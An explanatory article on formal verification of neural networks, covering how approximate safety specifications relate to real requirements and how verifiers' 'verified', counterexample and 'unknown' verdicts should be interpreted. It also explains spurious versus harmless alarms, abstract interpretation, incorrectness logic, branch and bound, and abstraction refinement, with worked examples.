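# Approximate safety specifications and what verification of AI systems reports

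## What does a verifier check, and what can it report?

Formal verification uses mathematical proof to show that a computer system meets a specification, which is a written statement of how the system should behave. The program that searches for the proof is called a verifier. Engineers have long applied formal verification to circuits and conventional software, and researchers now apply it to neural networks, the learned systems that recognise images, steer vehicles and process language. Testing runs the system on one input at a time, while a proof covers every input in some region, including those nobody thought to try.

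The specification for a learned system usually only approximates what people want. Nobody has a formula for "a picture of a pedestrian", so whoever writes the specification uses a substitute that a verifier can check. The verifier's report is about that substitute, so it can mislead even when the verifier has no bugs.

### Input condition and output condition

Once training ends, a neural network is a fixed function f that turns one list of numbers (pixel values, sensor readings) into another. Safety specifications for networks usually have the form that Manino, Farias and colleagues (2025), in *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level*, give:

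x ∈ A ⟹ f(x) ∈ B

The input condition A is the set of inputs that the specification covers. The output condition B is the set of outputs that it allows on those inputs. The network may do anything on inputs outside A.

Researchers have studied one specification of this kind more than any other: local robustness. Take a single input c, say a small photograph, and a distance ε, called the radius. The network must give the same label to every input within that distance of c:

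‖x − c‖ ≤ ε ⟹ arg max f(x) = arg max f(c)

A classifier produces one score per class, and "arg max" picks the class with the highest score. Distance is often measured as the largest change to any single number in the image. At a radius of 2/255, each colour value on the usual scale from 0 to 255 may move up or down by at most two steps. A 32-by-32 colour image contains 3,072 such values, so even this small neighbourhood holds up to 5^3072 images, which is too many to test them all.

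In this formula, the label to preserve is the one the network assigns to c. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (Vorobyov and Ilyushin, 2026) uses the correct class of c instead. The two versions differ when the network misclassifies c.

Other specifications cover ranges of physical quantities. The standard example is ACAS Xu, a set of 45 small networks that advise aircraft how to turn to avoid collisions. Each network takes five numbers describing the state of the aircraft, and ten written properties constrain the advice. ACAS Xu is one of the benchmarks in the yearly contest for verifiers that Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) describe in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*.

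The contest uses a common specification language, VNN-LIB, in which users describe what a *violation* would look like. *VNN-LIB 2.0* (Roy, Antony and colleagues, 2026) defines a query as satisfiable if some input makes all its assertions true together, and unsatisfiable otherwise. A robustness query therefore describes an input near c on which some other class scores highest. If the query is unsatisfiable, the network is robust at c.

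### The three verdicts

A verifier can report one of three results. "Verified" means it has proved that every input in A leads to an output in B. A counterexample is an input in A whose output falls outside B, and anyone can confirm it by running the network. "Unknown" means the verifier found neither a proof nor a counterexample, because its method was too coarse or it ran out of time or memory.

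At VNN-COMP, a correct proof or a valid counterexample scores 10 points, "unknown" scores nothing, and a wrong answer loses 150. On the 3,373 problems of the main track in 2026, the winning tool, α,β-CROWN, proved 1,982, found counterexamples to 1,182, and gave one incorrect result, leaving about 200 undecided. The fourth-placed tool, NeuralSAT, gave 94 answers that were either incorrect or lacked the required counterexample.

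A *sound* verifier reports "verified" only when the specification holds. A *complete* verifier, given enough time, always decides whether it holds. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, use a weaker notion of completeness, which requires only that the verifier approve every network that satisfies the specification. They point out that this is easy to meet, since a program can search for a counterexample by trial and error and answer "true" if it finds none. Such a program never rejects a robust network, but it is not sound. They also warn that soundness is always relative to some version of f. Existing tools analyze the network in ideal real-number arithmetic, while the deployed network rounds its numbers.

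The phrases "false positive" and "false negative" are best avoided here, because the literature uses them in opposite senses. *FAME* (2026), a paper on explaining the decisions of networks, describes soundness as "no false positives" and completeness as "no false negatives". Patrick Cousot, one of the founders of program analysis, instead attributes false negatives to unsound tools and false positives to incomplete ones in *Abstract Interpretation*. Both usages are correct, because *FAME* counts the certificate as the positive result and Cousot counts the warning. A neutral word for a warning is *alarm*, which means any report that the specification is or may be violated. A *missed violation* is a breach of people's requirements in a system or region of inputs that the verifier reported as verified.

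### Why exact answers cost so much

Most networks that verifiers handle are built from ReLUs, units that pass a positive number through unchanged and replace a negative one with zero. The graph of a ReLU therefore has two straight pieces. If we knew which piece every ReLU was on, the whole network would reduce to linear equations and inequalities, and standard linear programming could quickly determine whether the network satisfies the specification. But an ACAS Xu network has 300 ReLUs, which gives 2^300 possible combinations, roughly a 2 followed by 90 zeros, though many of these can never occur.

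*Reachability in Simple Neural Networks* (Sälzer and Lange, 2022) uses this observation to prove that the problem is NP-complete, repairing gaps in a 2017 argument. This means that no known algorithm avoids exponential running time in the worst case. The problem stays hard even for networks with one hidden layer and a single output. Some variants are harder. According to the survey of earlier results in *DNN Verification, Reachability, and the Exponential Function Problem* (2023), verification is PSPACE-hard for networks that compute with low-precision numbers (PSPACE is a class believed to be harder than NP), and no algorithm can decide it for some networks that operate on graphs.

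Complete verifiers use branch and bound. They compute a quick estimate of the possible outputs, and if that is inconclusive, they split the problem, for instance by fixing one ReLU to one piece, and try again on each part. An incomplete verifier stops after the quick estimate and returns "unknown" if that was not enough. The splitting can make complete verifiers much slower. In one experiment that Ladner and colleagues report, α,β-CROWN had up to 1,000 seconds for each of 60,000 robustness checks on six image classifiers trained for provable robustness. It ran out of time on 2,994 checks, about 5%. For the worst of the six networks, the figure was over 14%.

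### Checking a simpler set

The estimates that take little compute are based on *abstract interpretation*, which Patrick and Radhia Cousot published in 1977. In *A Personal Historical Perspective on Abstract Interpretation*, Cousot (2024) describes it as proving systems correct using sound, and sometimes complete, approximations of their behavior.

Cousot's introduction, *Abstract Interpretation in a Nutshell*, depicts each possible run of a program as a curve and the erroneous states as a forbidden zone. The program is safe if no curve enters the zone. Nobody can compute all the curves, so the analyser computes a simpler region that is certain to contain them. If that region stays outside the zone, so does every curve, and the program is proved safe. If the region overlaps the zone, the analyser cannot determine whether a curve enters the zone or only the extra space around the curves does.

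A lecture by Urban (2025), *Abstract Interpretation*, gives a shopping example with four prices: $9.95, $35.85, $24.95 and $4.85. Rounding each price up to the next ten dollars makes the sum easy and gives a safe upper limit of $90. The true total is $75.60. The rounded sum correctly shows that $100 is enough, but it raises a false alarm for a shopper with $80, who can also afford the items.

A set that contains the true set, like Cousot's region, is an *over-approximation* of it. A set that the true set contains, such as the handful of runs that a tester tries, is an *under-approximation*. If an over-approximation overlaps the forbidden zone only in its surplus, the part outside the true set, the result is a *spurious counterexample*, a violation that appears in the verifier's approximation but not when the real system runs. For networks, the over-approximation might be a range of possible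 values for each output. Verifiers can often shrink the surplus with further work.

Static analysts, who use tools to examine programs without running them, faced this problem long before anyone verified neural networks. A complete verifier exists for ReLU networks, though it is slow, but none can exist for programs in general, because any interesting question about all the runs of an arbitrary program is undecidable. An automatic tool must therefore fail on some programs. According to Cousot, it may never finish, be unsound, or raise false alarms. Designers who wanted tools that always finish and never miss an error had to accept false alarms. Urban describes such an analyser as answering either "yes" or "unknown", with an alarm when the answer is "unknown". Static analysts therefore had to decide how coarse an approximation their users would tolerate and what to do with the remaining alarms.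 They did very well for particular families of programs, and Cousot mentions industrial tools with few or no false alarms.

### Requirement and specification

So far we have taken the specification as given. Cousot describes verification as comparing what a program does with what it is supposed to do, but "what it is supposed to do" can mean two things. The *requirement* is what people want of the system, whether or not anyone has written it down exactly. The *specification* is the formal statement that the verifier checks. The guarantee that a sound verifier gives covers only the specification.

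We can treat a behaviour as a pair (x, y) of an input and the system's output for it. The requirement and the specification each permit some behaviours and forbid the rest. Suppose a car must never exceed 50 km/h in town. A specification with a limit of 45 is *strict* because it permits only acceptable driving but also forbids driving at 48, which is acceptable. A limit of 55 is *loose* because it permits all acceptable driving and some that is unacceptable. A limit of 45 in the centre with no limit elsewhere is *mismatched* because it forbids some acceptable driving and permits some that is unacceptable.

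| Specification | What it permits, next to what the requirement permits | What it forbids, next to what the requirement forbids |
|---|---|---|
| Strict | Only part of it (under-approximation) | All of it and more (over-approximation) |
| Loose | All of it and more (over-approximation) | Only part of it (under-approximation) |
| Mismatched | Leaves some out, adds some | Leaves some out, adds some |

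The table shows why the phrase "over-approximated specification" is ambiguous unless the author names the set being over-approximated. The permitted and forbidden pairs are complements, so enlarging one set shrinks the other. The phrase therefore means a loose specification if the author has the permitted set in mind, but a strict one if it's the forbidden set. Abstract interpretation adds to the ambiguity because it over-approximates a third set, the behaviours the system can produce.

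The same definitions apply to requirements that compare several runs. For example, the rule that a larger input must never lead to a smaller output compares two runs, so a behaviour is then a pair of runs. VNN-LIB 2.0 lets users write such rules by declaring the same network twice.

Real specifications often don't match their requirements. One VNN-COMP benchmark, safeNLP, deals with chatbots that have to disclose that they are not human when a user asks. The requirement is roughly that a classifier should recognise the question however the user phrases it. To write the specification, the designers generated rewordings of a question, converted each into a list of 30 numbers, and drew the smallest box around the results. The classifier must label every point in the box "positive". But a rewording that nobody generated may lie outside the box, where the specification allows any answer. The box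 also contains points that correspond to no sentence, because it is continuous and sentences are not. If the classifier fails at one of those points, the verifier has found a *harmless counterexample*, an input on which the real system breaks the specification but not the requirement. Running the network is enough to identify a spurious counterexample, but not a harmless one, because the network does produce the offending output. Recognising that a counterexample is harmless requires knowledge of the requirement. Sorting alarms into real, spurious and harmless ones, and deciding which to handle first, is called *triage*.

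### What widening a condition does

A specification of the form "x ∈ A ⟹ f(x) ∈ B" forbids exactly those input-output pairs whose input lies in A and whose output lies outside B. Widening A, for example by raising the radius in local robustness, applies the same demand to more inputs, so the forbidden set grows and the specification becomes stricter. Widening B allows more outputs, so the specification becomes looser. "Stricter" and "looser" here compare the new specification with the old one. Whether the new specification is strict or loose relative to the requirement depends on where the old one started.

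Widening both the input set A and the set of accepted outputs B generally makes the specification neither stricter nor looser than before, because it forbids new pairs on the added inputs and allows some previously forbidden pairs on the added outputs. A benchmark on electric power grids widens both sets. Its networks predict how to run a grid for a given demand, and the verifier varies the demand around a known case. The designers acknowledge that these variations do not exactly match physical laws, which widens A. They also accept small breaches of the grid's operating limits, which widens B.

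The rule for outputs assumes that B lists the permitted outputs, but VNN-LIB users list the forbidden ones, so for them relaxing either constraint makes the specification stricter. This caused trouble in VNN-COMP, where earlier editions allowed for rounding by accepting counterexamples that missed the written constraints by a small tolerance. Ladner and colleagues explain that this could create a counterexample to a problem that had none, so one tool could prove a property, another could refute it, and the judges might have to mark both as correct. Since 2026, a counterexample's input must meet the original constraints exactly. The organisers still allow a discrepancy of 0.0001 on the output side, but a counterexample that needs this allowance no longer counts against another tool's proof.

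## What does each verdict prove when the specification is only approximate?

Suppose a neural network controls a car's brakes and must always leave a gap of at least 2 m to the obstacle ahead. An engineer is deciding whether to approve either of two networks. Across all the approaches that the specification covers, the smallest gap is 3.0 m for network A, which is therefore safe, and 1.0 m for network B, which is therefore unsafe. The engineer doesn't know these figures, but the verifier can compute a lower bound on each network's gap, which is 2.4 m for A and 0.6 m for B. Both bounds are correct but pessimistic, because the verifier over-approximates what the networks do.

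The specification is a minimum gap of t metres. Setting t to 2 would match the requirement exactly in this toy case, but the other values of t represent specifications that only approximate their requirements.

| Threshold t | Network A (smallest gap 3.0 m, bound 2.4 m) | Network B (smallest gap 1.0 m, bound 0.6 m) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 m | Verified, and safe | Verified, but violates the requirement |
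| 2 m | Verified, and safe | Counterexample, a real violation |
| 2.5 m | Spurious alarm | Counterexample, real or harmless depending on the approach found |
| 4 m | Harmless counterexample | Counterexample, real or harmless depending on the approach found |

Only one of the two networks is safe, but their verdicts match at both 0.5 m and 4 m.

### The chain behind "verified"

For the car, a behaviour (an input paired with its output) is an approach together with the gap it ends with. We need four sets of behaviours (the letter B no longer stands for the output condition):

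- B, the behaviours that the system really produces
- B′, the region that the verifier computes in place of B
- S, the behaviours that the specification permits
- R, the behaviours that the requirement permits

Writing ⊆ for "is contained in", a pass proves that the system is safe if

B ⊆ B′ ⊆ S ⊆ R

A sound verifier guarantees B ⊆ B′ and establishes B′ ⊆ S by calculation. It does not check S ⊆ R, because R is not part of its input, but this inclusion holds if the specification is exact or strict. Together the three inclusions give B ⊆ R. For network A, every gap is at least 3.0 m, which is above the verifier's lower bound of 2.4 m, which is in turn above the 2 m threshold.

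If B ⊆ B′ is false, the system does something outside the verifier's region, and the pass proves nothing about that behaviour. A bug in the verifier or a false assumption can cause this. The gap depends on the tyres and the road as well as on the network, so a verifier that assumes dry asphalt computes too small a region for a car on ice. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, therefore want the model of a system's surroundings to over-approximate the system's effects wherever that is feasible. In conventional software, the false assumption may itself be a specification. According to the documentation of the Java verifier *OpenJML* (2014), a wrong specification for one method can hide errors in another by making some paths through the program look impossible.

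If B′ ⊆ S fails, the verifier cannot report "verified", but the system may still meet the specification. With a required distance of 2.5 m, the verifier raises an alarm for network A because its lower bound is 2.4 m, though the car never stops closer than 3.0 m. *Abstraction and Refinement* (Liu, Xing and colleagues, 2022) formalizes this idea for neural networks. The method replaces a network N with a smaller network whose output is never lower than N's, and checks whether that output stays within a limit. If it does, N's output does too. If the smaller network exceeds the limit on some input, the method runs N on that input, and the counterexample is spurious if N stays within the limit. In one of the paper's examples, N outputs 5 and the smaller network outputs 15, so a limit of 10 would produce a spurious counterexample.

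The tool raised an alarm on network A because B′ ⊆ S fails, but the bound of 2.4 m already proves the requirement, since B′ ⊆ R holds. If the tool had printed the bound instead of only the verdict, the engineer could have approved the network.

If S ⊆ R fails, a pass proves too little. Network B passes at 0.5 m because it always leaves at least 0.6 m, but this does not show that it leaves the 2 m someone may need. A better verifier would not catch this missed violation, because network B would still pass with the exact figure of 1.0 m.

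A broken link removes the argument for safety, but it does not make the system unsafe. Network A, for example, also passes at 0.5 m and is safe, but the engineer cannot tell from the verdict that it is safe.

### Counterexamples need the opposite inclusion

Now suppose the verifier returns an approach, and the engineer confirms on the real system that the gap is smaller than t. This behaviour is in B but outside S. To conclude that it is also outside R, we need R ⊆ S, which means that the specification permits everything acceptable. To draw a conclusion about R from a pass, we needed the reverse inclusion, S ⊆ R. Unless the specification is exact, at most one of these inclusions holds, so at most one of the two verdicts proves anything about the requirement.

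| Specification | "Verified" by a sound verifier | Counterexample reproduced on the real system |
|---|---|---|
| Exact (S = R) | The requirement holds | The system violates the requirement |
| Strict | The requirement holds | The system breaks the specification; the behaviour may be harmless |
| Loose | Only the specification holds; the system may still violate the requirement | The system violates the requirement |
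| Mismatched | Only the specification holds; the system may still violate the requirement | The system breaks the specification; the behaviour may be harmless |

"Verified" in the table covers only the inputs to which the specification applies. The right-hand column does not involve the region B′. Once an engineer has reproduced a counterexample, it no longer matters whether the tool that found it was sound.

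The table describes single behaviours, and a harmless one does not show that the network is safe. At 4 m, the verifier might return an approach on which network B stops 3.5 m away. The engineer would correctly judge this harmless, but network B also has an unsafe approach, ending at 1.0 m, that the verifier did not return. A spurious alarm under a loose specification does not show that the network is safe either. At a threshold of 0.8 m, network B triggers an alarm that nobody can reproduce, because it never stops closer than 1.0 m. An engineer who dismissed the alarm and approved the network would have approved an unsafe one.

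A mismatched specification can lead to the wrong verdict on both networks. For example, a specification might require a gap of at least 4 m on dry roads and set no minimum on wet roads. Network A, which is safe, fails if its 3.0 m gap occurs on a dry road. Network B, which is unsafe, passes if it comes close only on wet roads and the verifier's bound for dry roads is 4.2 m. Some specifications can be satisfied only by systems that make an error somewhere.

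### Checking the specification against the requirement

In *Verus-SpecGym*, Agarwal, Neamtu and colleagues (2026) call a specification "sound" if S ⊆ R and "complete" if R ⊆ S, whereas elsewhere these words describe the verifier. They had AI models write formal specifications for 581 programming problems, then tested the specifications on cases with known answers. An incorrect answer that the specification accepts refutes S ⊆ R, and a correct answer that it rejects refutes R ⊆ S.

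Their example is a program that must find the first position of a number in a sorted list, or return −1 if the number is absent. In the list 10, 20, 20, 20, 30, counting from zero, the first 20 is at position 1. A specification that requires only a position holding 20 is loose, because it also accepts position 3. One that doesn't allow −1 is strict, because it rejects a correct answer. Restricting the input has the opposite effect to restricting the output, because it makes the specification looser. If the specification covers only lists without repeated numbers, a program can pass and still return a nonsensical answer on the list above. If it omits the assumption that the list is sorted, a correct search program fails because it relies on the sorting.

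The best of the six models wrote specifications that passed every test for 77.8% of the problems, and the others did so for between 21.5% and 57.8%. The failures included both kinds of error. These figures may be too high, because Agarwal and colleagues found that success rates kept falling as they added more varied tests.

Requiring S = R may seem unrealistic when people have no firm view about many behaviours. *Semantic Guidance and Feedback for the Construction of Specifications and Implementations* (2013) relaxes this requirement by sorting behaviours into good, bad and "don't care". A specification is accurate if it accepts every good behaviour and rejects every bad one, and it may accept or reject the rest. If the engineer regards gaps under 1.8 m as bad, gaps over 2.2 m as good and anything between as "don't care", any minimum gap from 1.8 to 2.2 m gives an accurate specification.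 A pass then rules out bad behaviour. A counterexample no longer proves that the behaviour is bad, only that it is not good.

### Complete abstractions

Running the network on a counterexample shows whether it is spurious, but some alarms give only a bound, such as "the gap might be as small as 2.4 m", with no specific approach to run. Program analysts have therefore worked out conditions under which an alarm must be true, meaning that the system really breaks S. Their theory doesn't include the requirement R, so a true alarm may still be harmless.

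One such condition is *completeness* of the abstraction, meaning the kind of simplified set that the analysis uses. Take intervals of whole numbers, and write Int(X) for the smallest interval that contains a set X. A sound analysis returns an interval that contains all the program's possible results. A complete one returns exactly Int(B), the tightest interval around the true results, whatever set of inputs it starts from. (The word has a different meaning for verifiers, where it refers to always reaching a decision.)

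*A Correctness and Incorrectness Program Logic* (Bruni, Giacobazzi and colleagues, 2023) shows how completeness fails for a program that computes the absolute value of x. If x is −7 or 7, the only possible result is 7. But the analysis first replaces the two inputs with the interval from −7 to 7, which includes 0, so it returns the interval from 0 to 7. Dividing by the result then raises a false alarm about division by zero. This cannot happen if all the inputs have the same sign.

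The example carries over to neural networks. Intervals are complete for a single ReLU, according to Bruni and colleagues. Interval analysis can still lose precision when ReLUs are added. For x between −7 and 7, ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) equals the absolute value of x, so its maximum is 7, but a plain interval analysis bounds each term between 0 and 7 and therefore bounds the sum between 0 and 14.

Completeness rules out false alarms only if the specification is *expressible* in the abstraction, which for intervals means Int(S) = S. In that case, if B ⊆ S, then Int(B) ⊆ Int(S) = S, so a complete analysis passes the program. The specification "x is at least 0" is expressible as an interval with no upper end, but "x is not 0" is not expressible, because the smallest interval that contains every other number also contains 0. If a program's results are −5 and 5, even a complete analysis returns the interval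 from −5 to 5 and raises a false alarm about 0.

An interval can express a minimum gap, so a complete analysis of the car would return 3.0 m and 1.0 m. It would remove the spurious alarm at 2.5 m but not the harmless counterexample at 4 m. An interval cannot express the rule that a car must stop either before a junction or beyond it, because that rule permits two separate ranges of positions.

Some tools replace a property they cannot handle with an approximation, which depends on how the property is worded. *Practical Automated Partial Verification of Multi-Paradigm Real-Time Models* (2008) converts rules about continuous time into rules about discrete steps. In one example, the original rule allows a signal to be off for only a limited time. Converting this rule directly produces one that forbids the signal from ever being off, which is far too strict. Converting an equivalent rewording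 of the rule produces a much less strict version.

In *Complete abstract interpretations made constructive* (1998), Giacobazzi, Ranzato and Scozzari showed how to construct the smallest extension of an abstraction that makes it complete. This extension is often too large to use. Bruni and colleagues point out that making intervals complete for the simple test "is x negative?" would require adding so many sets that the abstraction nearly becomes the collection of all possible sets. They also cite a 2015 result that for every abstraction that simplifies anything and still tells some programs apart, there is a program on which every sound analysis raises at least one false alarm.

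### Incorrectness logic

Classical program logic, which Tony Hoare introduced in 1969, proves statements of the form {p} c {q}, which mean that if the program c starts in a state in p and finishes, it finishes in a state in q. Here q over-approximates the reachable states. Peter O'Hearn took the opposite approach in a 2020 paper. His *incorrectness logic* proves statements of the form [p] c [q], which mean that the program can reach every state in q from some state in p, so q under-approximates the reachable states. *Mizzle* (2026), which extends the idea to programs that run in parallel, credits de Vries and Koutavas with an earlier logic of this type in 2011.

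*Program analysis* (Bruni and Gori, 2024), a lecture on O'Hearn's paper, gives the example of a program that sets y to 42 if x is even. If y starts at 0, "y is 42" is not a valid result in incorrectness logic, because it includes the state where x is 1 and y is 42, which the program cannot reach. The result "y is 42 and x is even" is valid.

If q contains a state that the specification forbids, the program can reach that state, so the reported bug is a real breach of the specification. This holds even if the abstract domain cannot express the specification. For example, *The Program Logic of Abstract Interpretation* (2026) uses incorrectness reasoning to refute the specification "x is not 2", which intervals cannot express.

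However, if a tool based on incorrectness logic reports no bug, this does not show that none exists, because an analyst may drop any states from q, even all of them. For the car, such a tool might explore some of network B's approaches and report the one that ends at 1.0 m. If it explored only approaches that end beyond 3 m, it would report nothing. Incorrectness logic also cannot show that an alarm is false, because that requires proving that the program cannot reach the bad state. *Outcome Logic* (2023) objects that under-approximation does not capture every kind of bug, and proposes a single logic for both proving and refuting specifications.

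### Local completeness logic

Bruni and colleagues combine the two approaches. They give up on completeness for all inputs and ask for it only on the inputs at hand, which they call *local completeness*. The absolute-value program is locally complete for intervals if every input is negative, for example. Their *local completeness logic* derives a set q with two properties: the program can reach every state in q, and Int(q) = Int(B), so q spans the same interval as the full set of results. In terms of the chain,

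q ⊆ B ⊆ B′ = Int(q)

If the specification is expressible, checking q alone gives a definite answer. If q ⊆ S, then B ⊆ Int(q) ⊆ Int(S) = S, so the program is correct. If q contains a state outside S, the program can reach that state, so the alarm is true.

In *Local Completeness in Abstract Interpretation*, a shorter paper by Bruni, Giacobazzi and colleagues, one example program starts with a number x equal to 1 or 999. It may repeatedly subtract 1 while x is above 0 or add 1 while x is below 1000. So x can reach every whole number from 0 to 1000, but the logic can work with q = {0, 2, 1000}. These three numbers are enough to prove that x never exceeds 1000. They also refute the claim that x is always at least 100, since 0 and 2 are real violations.

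The specification "x is not 2" shows why expressibility matters. The set {0, 2, 1000} exposes the violation only by luck, because the logic could equally have derived {0, 1000}, which spans the same interval but contains no violation. An analyst who took {0, 1000} as proof that the specification holds would have been wrong.

A derivation can also get stuck, and where it gets stuck can be informative. In another example from Bruni and colleagues, a program starts with x at 11, adds 10 any number of times, and misbehaves if x ever equals 30. This never happens, but an analysis that tracks only whether x is positive, negative or zero cannot prove it. The derivation fails at the test "is x equal to 30?", and adding "x is not 30" to the abstraction lets the proof go through.

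Incorrectness logic is the special case in which all sets of states have the same abstraction. The condition Int(q) = Int(B) then holds for every q, so it no longer restricts anything. Such an abstraction can express only a specification that permits everything, which is why incorrectness logic cannot prove a program correct.

### True alarms that are harmless

Le, Raad and colleagues, including O'Hearn, ran into the gap between S and R as soon as they built a tool on incorrectness logic. Their paper, *Finding Real Bugs in Big Programs with Incorrectness Logic* (2022), describes a function that writes a value to whatever memory address its caller supplies. The logic can prove that the program crashes if the caller supplies the null address. But most programmers would not call this a bug, because they expect callers never to supply that address. The implicit specification, "no crash whatever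 the caller supplies", is strict because its input condition is too wide.

Their tool, Pulse-X, therefore separates *manifest* errors, which do not depend on how other code calls the function, from *latent* ones, which do. It generally reports only manifest errors and saves latent ones in case it finds a caller that triggers them. Le and colleagues prove that if a function in a complete program has a manifest error, then either the program never uses that function or some concrete run of the program reaches the error. The proof covers their mathematical model of programs, and in practice the tool still raised some false alarms, all involving code outside that model. It also found 15 new bugs in the encryption library OpenSSL, which the maintainers confirmed and fixed.

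Pulse-X's developers made an exception for memory leaks, where a program fails to release memory it no longer needs. Pulse-X reports latent leaks as well as manifest ones, because a leak is rarely the caller's fault and is usually easy to fix. The developers based this choice on their view of what programmers want, which is the requirement, rather than on logic.

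## Why do verifiers raise spurious alarms, and what removes them?

Suppose a network has one input x between 0 and 1 and two hidden units that both compute ReLU(x). The output is the first unit minus the second, so it is always 0. The specification requires an output of at most 0.5, which the network satisfies.

A verifier based on intervals keeps only the lowest and highest value of each unit. Here both units range from 0 to 1 and the output is their difference, so the verifier computes an output range from 0 − 1 = −1 to 1 − 0 = 1 and raises an alarm. The alarm is spurious because no input sets one unit to 1 and the other to 0. The verifier can't rule out that combination because the intervals don't record that the two units share an input.

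Splitting the input range at 0.5 removes the alarm. If x is between 0 and 0.5, so are both units, and their difference is at most 0.5. The same bound holds if x is between 0.5 and 1. The two halves cover every input, so the verifier has a proof. With n equal pieces the bound is 1/n, so proving a limit of 0.1 takes ten pieces. No number of pieces proves a limit of exactly 0, although the network satisfies that limit too. A verifier that keeps the formula x − x instead of two ranges gets 0 without splitting. Most remedies for spurious alarms either divide the problem into cases or keep more information about how values depend on each other.

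Suppose people accept any output up to 0.5, but the specification requires an output of at most −0.1. The verifier raises an alarm again, and this time anyone can reproduce it, because the real output is 0 on every input. Splitting the range further does not remove the alarm, because it comes from the specification being stricter than what people accept, not from the verifier's approximation. All the counterexamples are therefore harmless.

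A strict specification can also make spurious alarms more frequent, because it leaves less room for the verifier's error. With two pieces, the verifier proves a limit of 0.5 but not one of 0.4. An engineer who set the limit at 0.4 to leave a safety margin would get a spurious alarm, and could remove it by adding a third piece or going back to 0.5.

### Linear relaxation of ReLU

Many verifiers use tighter shapes than intervals. Qin, Dvijotham and colleagues (2019), in *Verification of Non-Linear Specifications for Neural Networks*, describe a standard one. Suppose the verifier already knows that the number z entering a ReLU lies between l and u. If l is at least 0, the ReLU's output h equals z. If u is at most 0, h equals 0. Neither case needs any approximation. If the range includes both signs, the verifier replaces the bent graph of the ReLU with a triangle:

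h ≥ 0,  h ≥ z,  h ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l)

The first two conditions keep h on or above the two pieces of the ReLU. The third keeps it on or below the straight line that joins the ends of the graph. All three are linear, so if the specification is also linear, a standard solver can quickly find the largest output that the relaxed network allows.

In the toy network l is 0, so the relaxation is exact and the verifier proves that the output is 0. The relaxation loses precision if x ranges from −1 to 1. The third condition becomes h ≤ (x + 1)/2, and at x = 0 the triangle allows any h from 0 to 0.5. Because the relaxation treats each unit separately, it allows the first unit to be 0.5 while the second is 0. The output is then 0.5, which is the worst case over the whole range, compared with 1 for intervals. With the triangle, the verifier can therefore prove a limit of 0.5, but it raises a spurious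 alarm if the limit is 0.25.

### Branch and bound

Complete verifiers remove such alarms by splitting the problem, often on the sign of a ReLU's input instead of on x itself. Zhang, Bandara and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Neural Network Verification via Order Leading Exploration of Branch-and-Bound Trees*, describe the procedure:

1. Compute a lower bound on the margin by which the network satisfies the specification. If the bound is positive, this part of the problem is finished.
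2. If the bound is negative, run the real network on the input that the relaxation suggests. If the network breaks the specification there, stop and report a counterexample.
3. Otherwise pick a ReLU and split the problem in two, one part where its input is at least 0 and one where its input is negative. Repeat from step 1 on both parts.

For the toy network with a limit of 0.25, the first bound on the margin is 0.25 − 0.5 = −0.25. The relaxation gives x = 0 as a counterexample, but the real output there is 0, so the counterexample is spurious. The verifier then splits on the first unit. Both units equal x if x is at least 0, and both equal 0 if x is negative. The output is 0 in either case, so one split completes the proof.

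Each split replaces the triangle that approximates a ReLU with a straight line. Once the verifier has fixed every ReLU as active or inactive, no approximation remains and any counterexample it finds is real, so the method is complete.

A specification can be false even when the verifier's first counterexamples are spurious. In an example from Zhang and colleagues, the first bound is −2.1 and its counterexample is spurious. Splitting the problem into two parts gives bounds of −2 and −1.8, both with spurious counterexamples. Splitting again gives four parts. Two have a bound of 0.4, which proves the specification for those parts, and a third has a bound of −0.3 and another spurious counterexample. The fourth has a bound of −1.4 and a counterexample that violates the specification on the real network.

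Oliva, the tool Zhang and colleagues built, prioritises parts that look more likely to contain a violation, based on their bounds and how many times they have been split. In the example, it finds the real counterexample after checking five parts instead of seven. On 690 problems with five image classifiers, it was up to 25 times faster than existing tools on handwritten digits and up to 80 times faster on small colour photographs. The speedup was largest on problems where the network violated the specification.

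Splitting does not always improve the bound immediately. With the triangle it can never make the bound worse, but α,β-CROWN adjusts the slopes of its lines after each split and can end up with a slightly worse fit. Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Mining Verdict Boundaries for Neural Network Verification*, measured how often this happens on five networks by following each chain of splits from the original problem down to a final part. The share of chains in which the bound never got worse was above 97% on four of the networks and 72% on the fifth. Their tool, BMiner, uses this regularity to split on several ReLUs at once and skip the calculations in between. The faster of its two versions took 17% to 29% less time on average than α,β-CROWN.

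### Counterexample-guided refinement

Another approach, counterexample-guided abstraction refinement, simplifies the whole network and restores detail only where a spurious counterexample shows it is needed. Researchers developed it for other kinds of system around 2000. *Tighter Abstract Queries in Neural Network Verification* (Cohen, Elboher and colleagues, 2022) illustrates it with a network that has one input, two hidden ReLUs and one output. For positive inputs, the hidden units compute 10x and x, and the output is 3 times the first plus 4 times the second, for a total of 34x. The specification requires an output of at most 800 for every x from 20 to 21. The true maximum is 714, so the specification holds.

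The method has four steps:

- *Abstract.* Merge the two hidden units into one. The new unit takes the larger incoming weight, 10, and the sum of the outgoing weights, 3 + 4 = 7. Its output, 70x, is never below the original's.
- *Check.* Verify the smaller network. At x = 20 it outputs 1,400, which is over the limit.
- *Replay.* Run the original network on x = 20. It outputs 680, so the counterexample is spurious.
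- *Refine.* Split the merged unit again and go back to the check.

If the simplified network passes the check, the original does too, because its output is never higher than the simplified network's. The refinement loop must end, because in the worst case it restores the entire original network. That happens here, so checking the original directly would have been quicker.

Cohen and colleagues reduce this waste by adjusting the limit along with the network. In the example, the merged network's output exceeds the original's by at least 686 for every x from 20 to 21. The verifier can therefore raise the limit for the merged network from 800 to 1,486. The merged network never outputs more than 1,470 on this range, so the check succeeds without refinement. It still proves that the original network's output never exceeds 800 on this range.

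A better choice of abstraction also helps. Liu and colleagues add an operation that freezes a unit at its highest or lowest possible value, choosing the one that can only raise the output. In the earlier example, where merging raised an output of 5 to 15, freezing one unit instead gives 7, which stays within the limit of 10. Their method undoes merges and freezes until the current counterexample disappears, choosing at each step the change that restores the most accuracy. It cut the running time of two exact verifiers by up to 86.3% and 78.0%, and was 11.6 to 26.6 times faster than an earlier refinement tool that only merged units.

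### How many alarms are spurious?

Computing the exact share of inputs on which a specification holds is usually too expensive, but two cheaper measurements enclose it. A verifier gives the share of test inputs for which it finds a proof. An attack, which repeatedly nudges an input in the direction that makes a violation more likely, gives the share for which it finds no counterexample. The true share lies between the two:

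share proved ≤ share where the specification holds ≤ share not refuted

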